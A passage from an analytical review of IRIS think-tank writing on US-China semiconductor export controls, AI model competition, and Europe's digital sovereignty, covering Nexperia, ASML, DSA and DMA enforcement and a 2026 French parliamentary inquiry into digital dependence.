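None of this proves that the controls do more good than harm. They can delay a determined competitor but probably not stop it, and the note doesn't specify how much delay would count as success. Bourgeot argues more convincingly that the controls have accelerated China's drive for self-reliance and are causing Nvidia and AMD to lose the Chinese market. But that drive began before the controls. The Institut Montaigne, another Paris think tank, cites estimates that China spent between €87 billion and €140 billion on its chip industry from 2014 to 2024. The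 controls added a captive market, because Chinese firms that would have preferred Nvidia had to consider Huawei. Even so, China can be trying harder because of the controls and still be further behind than it would have been without them. Teer, who is critical of Trump's bargaining, nevertheless finds that the controls limited China's ability to make advanced AI chips.

### The charge that Washington has no industrial policy

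The note ends by criticising the United States for relying on sanctions "without a real industrial policy" or research policy. This criticism is odd after several paragraphs on the CHIPS Act. It is also hard to reconcile with the Institut Montaigne's figures, which put total American support, including tax credits, close to €100 billion, comparable to China's.

The note's evidence supports a narrower criticism than the one it makes. The US government has an industrial policy, but it is inconsistent, which is a problem because chip plants take years to build. The government subsidises factories, threatens 100% tariffs on the chips those factories' customers import, and then sells exemptions from its own export rules. In 2025 the Trump administration took a 10% stake in Intel by converting aid that Biden had already granted into shares, which added little new money. The note gives Intel's 2024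 loss as $1 billion, but it was almost $19 billion, so Intel needed help more than the note suggests.

### What the contest costs Europe

Two Dutch companies show how Europe gets caught between the two powers. Nexperia, owned by the Chinese group Wingtech since 2019, makes simple chips in very large numbers. About 70% of the chips from its European factories go to China for the final stages of production. The IRIS note puts Nexperia's share of the world market for automotive components at 40%, but that figure applies only to basic parts such as transistors and diodes.

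According to the note, Washington threatened to blacklist Wingtech, the Dutch and American governments agreed to remove Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and China retaliated in October 2025 by blocking exports. A new Dutch government then gave control back in November. Several of these details are wrong. The United States had already blacklisted Wingtech in December 2024, and in September 2025 it extended the blacklist to companies at least half-owned by a listed firm, including Nexperia. A day later the Dutch economy minister took powers over the company under a 1952 law. An Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive at the request of other Nexperia managers. The minister cited poor governance, though court papers show that American officials had told the Dutch that the chief executive would almost certainly have to be replaced. In November the same minister, still in office, suspended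 his order, but the court's decision stayed in force, so Wingtech did not get control back.

The note's description of the harm to Europe is still accurate. Carmakers that keep almost no stock suddenly risked having to halt production for lack of very cheap parts.

ASML's case concerns lost sales. Under American pressure, the Netherlands began in 2023 to require licences for some of ASML's older machines as well. The note judges these rules ineffective, because a committee of the US Congress found that Chinese firms had bought about $38 billion of chipmaking equipment in 2024. But three of the five suppliers counted were American, so the figure doesn't prove that the Dutch were lax. Teer points out an unfairness that the note misses: Washington was removing obstacles for its own exporters while keeping the power to block European ones. FW.MEDIA's *Pourquoi ASML est devenue une cible stratégique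 de Washington* (2026) suggests that American pressure on the company had not eased by June.

Teer considers China the greater danger to Europe because it can halt whole industries by withholding minerals, and events in 2026 support him. At the end of July, China placed fourteen European companies under export control, according to Intelligence Online's *Pékin a frappé les semi-conducteurs de pointe français* (2026). They included the German arms maker Rheinmetall and three French entities.

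### Arms race, data centres and bubble

IRIS's other writers on the subject disagree about what kind of contest this is. Meneut (2025), in *La rivalité technologique sino-américaine est-elle une course aux écosystèmes ?*, treats it as an arms race between two networks of firms, banks, universities and public bodies. In his view, most of the technologies have military uses, so each government expects to lose by holding back, whatever the other does, and neither stops. As an example of how China builds such networks, he describes Hefei, where officials deal directly with company heads and control an investment holding worth $86 billion, alongside 1,400 research institutes.

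His evidence tends to make China look stronger than it is. He cites an Australian ranking that puts China ahead in 57 of 64 critical technologies, but the ranking counts highly cited research papers, not products. He also mistakenly attributes Android to Microsoft instead of Google. The truce of late 2025, in which both sides suspended restrictions, fits poorly with his model, which predicts constant escalation, although he allows for tacit restraint when each side can see what the other is doing.

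Barbet looks at where the American chips go, including Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and others to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centres by 2029. He worries that firms which already dominate each stage of the industry are now building together, and cites a Yale scholar's comparison with Ford, General Motors and Toyota sharing giant factories. He also doubts that electricity supply can keep up; the first site, in Texas, relies on gas turbines.

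He exaggerates how exceptional Stargate is. He puts Amazon's spending at about $30 billion in 2025, but its capital investment that year exceeded $120 billion, about as much as Stargate would spend annually. He also reports that the United States accounts for a third of world spending on AI data centres, as much as Europe and China together, which is more relevant to the rivalry.

Bourgeot thinks much of this spending rests on a financial bubble, a theme IRIS had already taken up in *AI Bubble and Military Bottleneck* (2025). He argues that cheap Chinese models threaten the valuations of American technology companies. Chip stocks did lose a quarter of their value in October and November 2026, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026). But the worries listed in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in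 a year* (Reuters, November 2026) were financing, returns on AI spending and a possible slowdown in data centre construction, not Chinese competition.

### Chip rules and models in late 2026

The truce has not ended the dispute over chips. China's suspension of its widest rare-earth controls ends in November 2026, according to Ifri (2026). In June the US Commerce Department moved to close what it called gaps in its chip rules, and China's commerce ministry accused it of abusing export controls, as Xinhua's *L'abus des contrôles à l'exportation par les Etats-Unis perturbe les chaînes industrielles* (2026) reported. On 13 November Beijing issued another warning after news that a company had obtained H800s, 2023 chips that had been banned for three years, according to Euronews' *Chine–États-Unis : Pékin met en garde après l'obtention de puces H800 interdites* (2026).

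Controls may also be spreading from chips to models. Bourgeot writes that in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two models by the American company Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which led to the models' suspension worldwide. Any such block was temporary, since Anthropic made a successor, Fable 5.2, generally available in November.

American companies still have the best models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, ranked Gemini 4 Neon third, after Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. China leads in open-weight models, whose weights (the trained numbers that make them work) anyone can download. Raschka (December 2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro first among them.

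Bourgeot sees this openness as diplomacy. Free or cheap models win over developing countries that can't afford American ones, and in time they may create a market for Chinese chips and cloud services. He added that it remained to be seen whether Chinese companies would keep the promise. In mid-November Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg (November 2026) reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*. Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed, so it has never opened the models it most wants to sell.

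## Can Europe control its own digital technology?

### Equipment, software and content

Thibout gave his fullest answer on 12 November 2020, at the Assemblée nationale's hearing on digital sovereignty. He defined digital sovereignty as the supreme power of a state, a nation or an individual to control its data and the tools that collect, store, process and transmit them. In his view, that power has to cover three layers. The equipment layer includes servers, undersea cables, microprocessors, metals such as cobalt, and energy. The software layer includes applications and the protocols that let machines communicate. The content layer is everything people write and share online.

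Thibout told the deputies that only the United States and China had reached this level of control. China had started far behind, with no root servers, undersea cables or technology giants of its own. It attracted foreign companies with the promise of its huge market and imported their technology. It then filtered the data crossing its borders, built national equivalents of the American services and censored what people posted. Thibout took China's rise as proof that dependence is not inevitable, though he didn't recommend the censorship.

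But neither the United States nor China is fully sovereign by Thibout's own definition. Both need chips or chipmaking machines from abroad, and American industry needs Chinese rare earths. Control is a matter of degree, and what matters in practice is how well a country would cope if a supplier cut it off. Thibout also exaggerated American control when he said that 97% of digital communications between Europe and Asia pass through the United States. Most of the cable capacity between the two continents runs through Egypt and the Red Sea.

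### Europe's bet on open markets

Thibout began his testimony with a warning from 2008, when military experts assessed Microsoft's offer to supply software for more than 180,000 workstations at the French defence ministry. They wrote that the US National Security Agency put backdoors into American software and that France would lose its national sovereignty by signing the contract. The ministry signed anyway, and renewed the contract in 2013 and 2017.

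Some of the experts, speaking anonymously, blamed corruption. Thibout did not rule it out, but he preferred a broader explanation. Since the 1970s, he argued, European governments had put economic interests ahead of the national interest. They had bet that the free movement of goods and capital would benefit everyone and make war impossible. So they bound themselves to free trade, undistorted competition and a 3% limit on budget deficits, while the United States and China ignored such rules whenever it suited them.

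This explains the general climate better than it explains the Microsoft contract. EU law lets governments depart from market rules to protect essential security interests, so the defence ministry could have chosen another supplier. The gendarmerie, France's military police, began moving to open-source software in the early 2000s under the same European rules.

### The strategist state

Thibout wanted France and Europe to copy how the United States manages innovation. A "strategist state" would set long-term goals for research and industry, direct money towards them and use public procurement to give new suppliers their first customers. He also wanted the Joint European Disruptive Initiative to become a European agency modelled on DARPA, which funds and coordinates research without carrying it out itself. He told the deputies that he took part in the initiative he was recommending. The EU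 has since tried part of the idea through the European Innovation Council, which it launched in 2021 with about €10 billion for seven years.

Thibout's most radical proposal was to change the EU treaties, which he said prevented a government from favouring a national company, or even a European company over a foreign one. Philippe Latombe, the mission's rapporteur, asked whether he would change them even if some members dropped out. "Yes, of course," Thibout replied. He thought the 27 members would never agree on a common ambition, since Ireland, for example, would hardly act against companies with their European headquarters there.

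But amending the treaties requires the agreement of all 27 member states, so his remedy depends on the consensus he considered unrealistic. It would also remove only part of the obstacle, because the duty to treat American bidders equally comes largely from a World Trade Organization agreement on public procurement, which the EU would have to renegotiate or leave.

As an immediate measure, Thibout suggested the "Spécial France" marking, which restricts information to French nationals even when it is not classified. He thought the government could apply it to the Health Data Hub, a national platform for medical data that Microsoft hosted. The marking comes from the rules on defence secrets, and he admitted that he was no specialist. Even with the marking, the government would still have had to find a new host for the data.

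The deputy Denis Masséglia doubted that France, with its small market, could compete alone. He contrasted its five-year, €1.5 billion AI plan with the more than €7 billion that China had invested in 2017. Thibout answered that France had looked just as weak in 1945, before public investment and planning made it a rival that Americans feared. He suggested paying for a new plan with public debt, because French citizens held much of it. In fact, foreign investors held about half. Toledano and Thibout's joint interview puts all French research spending, public and private, at €60 billion, against $200 billion for the GAFAM.

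Masséglia then pointed out that post-war France had concentrated on two or three technologies, such as nuclear power. In digital technology, he said, nobody knows what will succeed, and anyone who did know would invest in it and keep quiet. Thibout conceded that politicians jump from one fashionable technology to another, and proposed that they consult scientists more. This reply is weak because scientists can judge what is possible but not what people will buy. He could have given a better one by pointing to DARPA, which backs many risky projects and expects most to fail.

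### Why he expects little from regulation

Thibout urged the deputies to give up "the cult of regulation". He argued that breaking up the GAFAM would do little for Europe because it would not create European giants. He cited Standard Oil and AT&T, whose break-ups in his view replaced monopolies with oligopolies. The break-up of AT&T did let new competitors into the American telephone market, but they were mostly American, so his point about Europe still holds.

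He also predicted that the Digital Services Act (DSA) and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which the European Commission proposed a month later, would be merely defensive. The DSA requires platforms to act on reports of illegal content and to explain why they remove content. The largest platforms must also assess the risks their services create. The DMA sets rules in advance for dominant "gatekeepers", which may not, for example, rank their own services above competitors' services.

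By September 2025 he was calling fines "showcase actions". In his interview with IRIS, he argued that the Commission was reluctant to antagonise American companies because it had relied on them to build its legitimacy and its independence from the member states. He added that national regulators see themselves as helpers of business and punish companies mainly when the public expects toughness.

IRIS's *When Trump defends his GAFAM* gives another reason, the attitude of European companies. The essay resembles Thibout's other work, but nothing confirms that he wrote it, so it should not be attributed to him. It responds to a memorandum that Trump signed on 21 February 2025 against the "overseas extortion" of American companies. The memorandum threatened tariffs over digital taxes in six countries, including France, and over foreign regulations that hold American firms back.

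According to the essay, Europe had not been very combative. The GAFAM spend heavily on lobbying in Brussels, but large European corporations have had close ties with officials for decades. If those corporations wanted a harder line, officials would probably listen. Instead, the corporations have defended their American suppliers because they depend on them for cloud computing and advertising. This explanation is the essay's most useful idea because it accounts for timid policy without assuming that the GAFAM control governments directly.

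One of the essay's examples is the French digital tax, which since 2019 has taken 3% of large firms' revenue from certain digital services. According to the essay, which gives no source for this, the finance ministry developed the tax with the American companies' lobbyists and had senators discreetly amend it to suit some of those companies. French trade bodies opposed the tax because they expected American firms to pass on the cost. Amazon did, raising its fees for French sellers by 3%.

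French business organisations also helped to weaken the "sovereign cloud" policy, and ministers ended up encouraging the use of Microsoft and Google technology. The results include Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini created to run Microsoft's cloud software, and S3NS, a similar venture between Thales and Google. These arrangements put French companies in charge of the data, but the software still comes from the United States.

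### The case for regulation

Joëlle Toledano expects more from regulation. In her joint interview with Thibout, she described platforms that try to create a world their users never want to leave, so that they can sell more of their attention to advertisers. She said a French company with the same power and under the same rules would behave the same way. She therefore wants rules that change the business model by dealing with market power and harmful content together.

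She said Europe needed this before it could develop its own systems, which would still take time. She and Thibout therefore disagree less than it first appears. He is right that rules don't create companies, but a European hotel-booking or price-comparison site can hardly grow if Google ranks its own service first.

Critics also accuse the two laws of censorship. The Trump administration is the loudest, but Thibout also called the DSA "censorial" in 2025, and in 2020 he warned that the Commission's interest in moderating content was "a bit dangerous". The Commission answers that the DSA does not require platforms to remove lawful content. Its first DSA fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned transparency, including misleading verification badges and researchers' access to data. The charge is stronger against platforms' duty to assess risks, because those risks include effects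 on elections and public debate, which lawful posts can also cause.

In *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, her Ifri study, Velliet (2026) urges Europe not to weaken its digital rules, arguing that any retreat would signal to foreign governments that they can bargain over them. She advises the EU to present the DSA as a transparency law and avoid appearing to single out American firms. Unlike Thibout, she treats regulation and technological independence as complementary. She also wants European companies to identify where American pressure could hurt them.

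### Did Europe give in to Washington?

Thibout predicted in September 2025 that European institutions would "more or less comply with American demands, while trying to save face". He expected new fines, and perhaps new laws, but nothing that would seriously hinder the companies' expansion. The prediction is hard to test, because he could dismiss any fine as face-saving. But it would be wrong if the EU kept its laws intact, enforced them despite retaliation and made the companies change how they do business.

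The EU has begun to loosen its digital laws. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify several of them, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. An inquiry report from France's lower house, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d'enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), called the package a retreat that satisfied Big Tech. Under American pressure, France dropped a plan to raise its digital tax. In January 2026 Poland's president vetoed a bill to implement the Digital Services Act (DSA) there.

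The pressure came from within Europe as well as from the United States. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had called for a pause in applying the AI Act, as had about 50 chief executives, including those of ASML, Airbus and the French AI company Mistral. Velliet finds it hard to separate American influence from Europe's own priorities. The executives' appeal fits the IRIS essay's argument that large European companies often want looser rules too.

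The forecast has been less accurate on enforcement. Three weeks after the fine against X, the United States barred the former commissioner Thierry Breton and four campaigners against disinformation and online hate from entering the country. The Commission continued its enforcement, and on 23 July 2026 it fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting app developers. This was the company's first penalty under the DMA (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty*). The next day Trump announced a trade investigation of the EU and promised "a substantial TARIFF" (Superville and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*).

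The risk of retaliation was obvious beforehand. Trump had threatened France in June with a 100% surcharge over its digital tax, according to Electron Libre's *The GAFA Tax*. A Commission that only wanted to look tough could have chosen a less risky way to do it. The fine was small, at roughly 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, when the DMA allows up to 10%. The orders that came with it matter more. Google had 60 days to treat competing services fairly in search and to let developers direct users to cheaper offers outside its app store, according to *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？* (冯, 2026). If Google complies fully, that will be stronger evidence against Thibout's forecast than any fine.

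Trump's complaint that Europe targets American companies is only partly fair. Three days before the Google decision, the Commission fined the Chinese marketplace AliExpress €550 million over unsafe and illegal products, and it had already fined Temu, a Chinese competitor (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*). But the DMA does fall more heavily on American firms. Five of the seven gatekeepers the Commission had named by 2024 were the GAFAM.

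*EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act against unfair online practices and a separate reform that could bring fines of up to 6% of turnover. The Commission also announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the DSA (European Commission, 2026). It took a softer approach with Meta, accepting the company's promise of simpler complaint systems on Facebook and Instagram (EUbusiness, *Brussels accepts Meta commitments to simplify reporting of illegal content*, 2026). So far, Thibout's forecast fits Europe's changes to its laws better than its enforcement of them.

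### The data agreement

The IRIS essay also expected the EU's Court of Justice to strike down the Data Privacy Framework, the Commission's July 2023 decision that the United States adequately protects Europeans' personal data. The GDPR allows companies to send that data freely to another country only if the Commission has made such a decision. The court had already struck down two earlier decisions on the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance.

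The agreement relies partly on an American oversight board for surveillance and privacy. Trump strengthened the case against the agreement in January 2025 when he dismissed the board's three Democratic members. The EU's security research institute, EUISS, thought he had probably doomed the agreement.

The first ruling, in September 2025, upheld the agreement. The General Court, the EU's lower court, rejected a challenge by Latombe, the deputy who had questioned Thibout in 2020. The judges assessed the decision as it stood in 2023, so they did not consider the dismissals. Latombe's appeal to the Court of Justice was still pending in April 2026, and in July the French inquiry described the agreement as "still fragile". The essay's prediction may still come true, but the agreement did not end quickly.

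### What the 2026 inquiry found

Latombe also chaired that inquiry, which examined France's digital dependence from February to July 2026. The Green deputy Cyrielle Chatelain, whose group had requested it, was the rapporteur. The inquiry heard 112 people and sent questionnaires to ministries and public bodies.

Dependence was very uneven. French suppliers provided 69% of the applications whose failure could endanger public order or lives. The weak point was the ordinary software underneath, where almost every ministry relied on Microsoft for operating systems and office tools. Many also used Oracle for databases and VMware for running several systems on one machine. Such customers find it hard to switch when prices rise. After the chip company Broadcom bought VMware, some public bodies reported price increases of between 60% and 800%.

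The inquiry estimated that French public bodies pay American software companies about €1.5 billion a year, and that open-source software could already replace €1 billion of this spending. Both figures are rough. The inquiry extrapolated the €1.5 billion from purchases through the state's central buying agency, which handles about 40% of the market, assuming that other purchases follow the same pattern. The savings would be smaller at first, because ministries would have to pay for migration and training.

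The gendarmerie shows that such a change is possible. Fewer than 2% of its workstations have Microsoft Office, it spends about €1 million a year on proprietary licences, and it has saved an estimated €534 million since 2004. Its example also weakens Masséglia's objections to Thibout, because a government can replace its word processor without a market of several hundred million people or a correct guess about the next great technology.

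American cloud services are harder to replace, but France has made some progress. In 2025, suppliers with France's strictest security certificate received almost half of central government's orders under its main public cloud contract. The health data platform has finally left Microsoft, without the "Spécial France" marking that Thibout proposed. But the national employment agency still spent 83% of its cloud budget on three American suppliers, and the family benefits fund about 98%.

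Some people have already lost access to American digital services. After the United States imposed sanctions on Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, American companies cut off his digital services, and he also lost the use of his payment cards. The inquiry judged that France should prepare for a general cut-off, and warned that even an interruption of software updates would leave systems vulnerable.

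AI is creating new dependence on American companies. Several ministries use models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in a survey of 1,867 public employees, 55% admitted to using chatbots informally. The state's own assistant, which runs on Mistral's models, was due to reach only 10,000 officials by June 2026.
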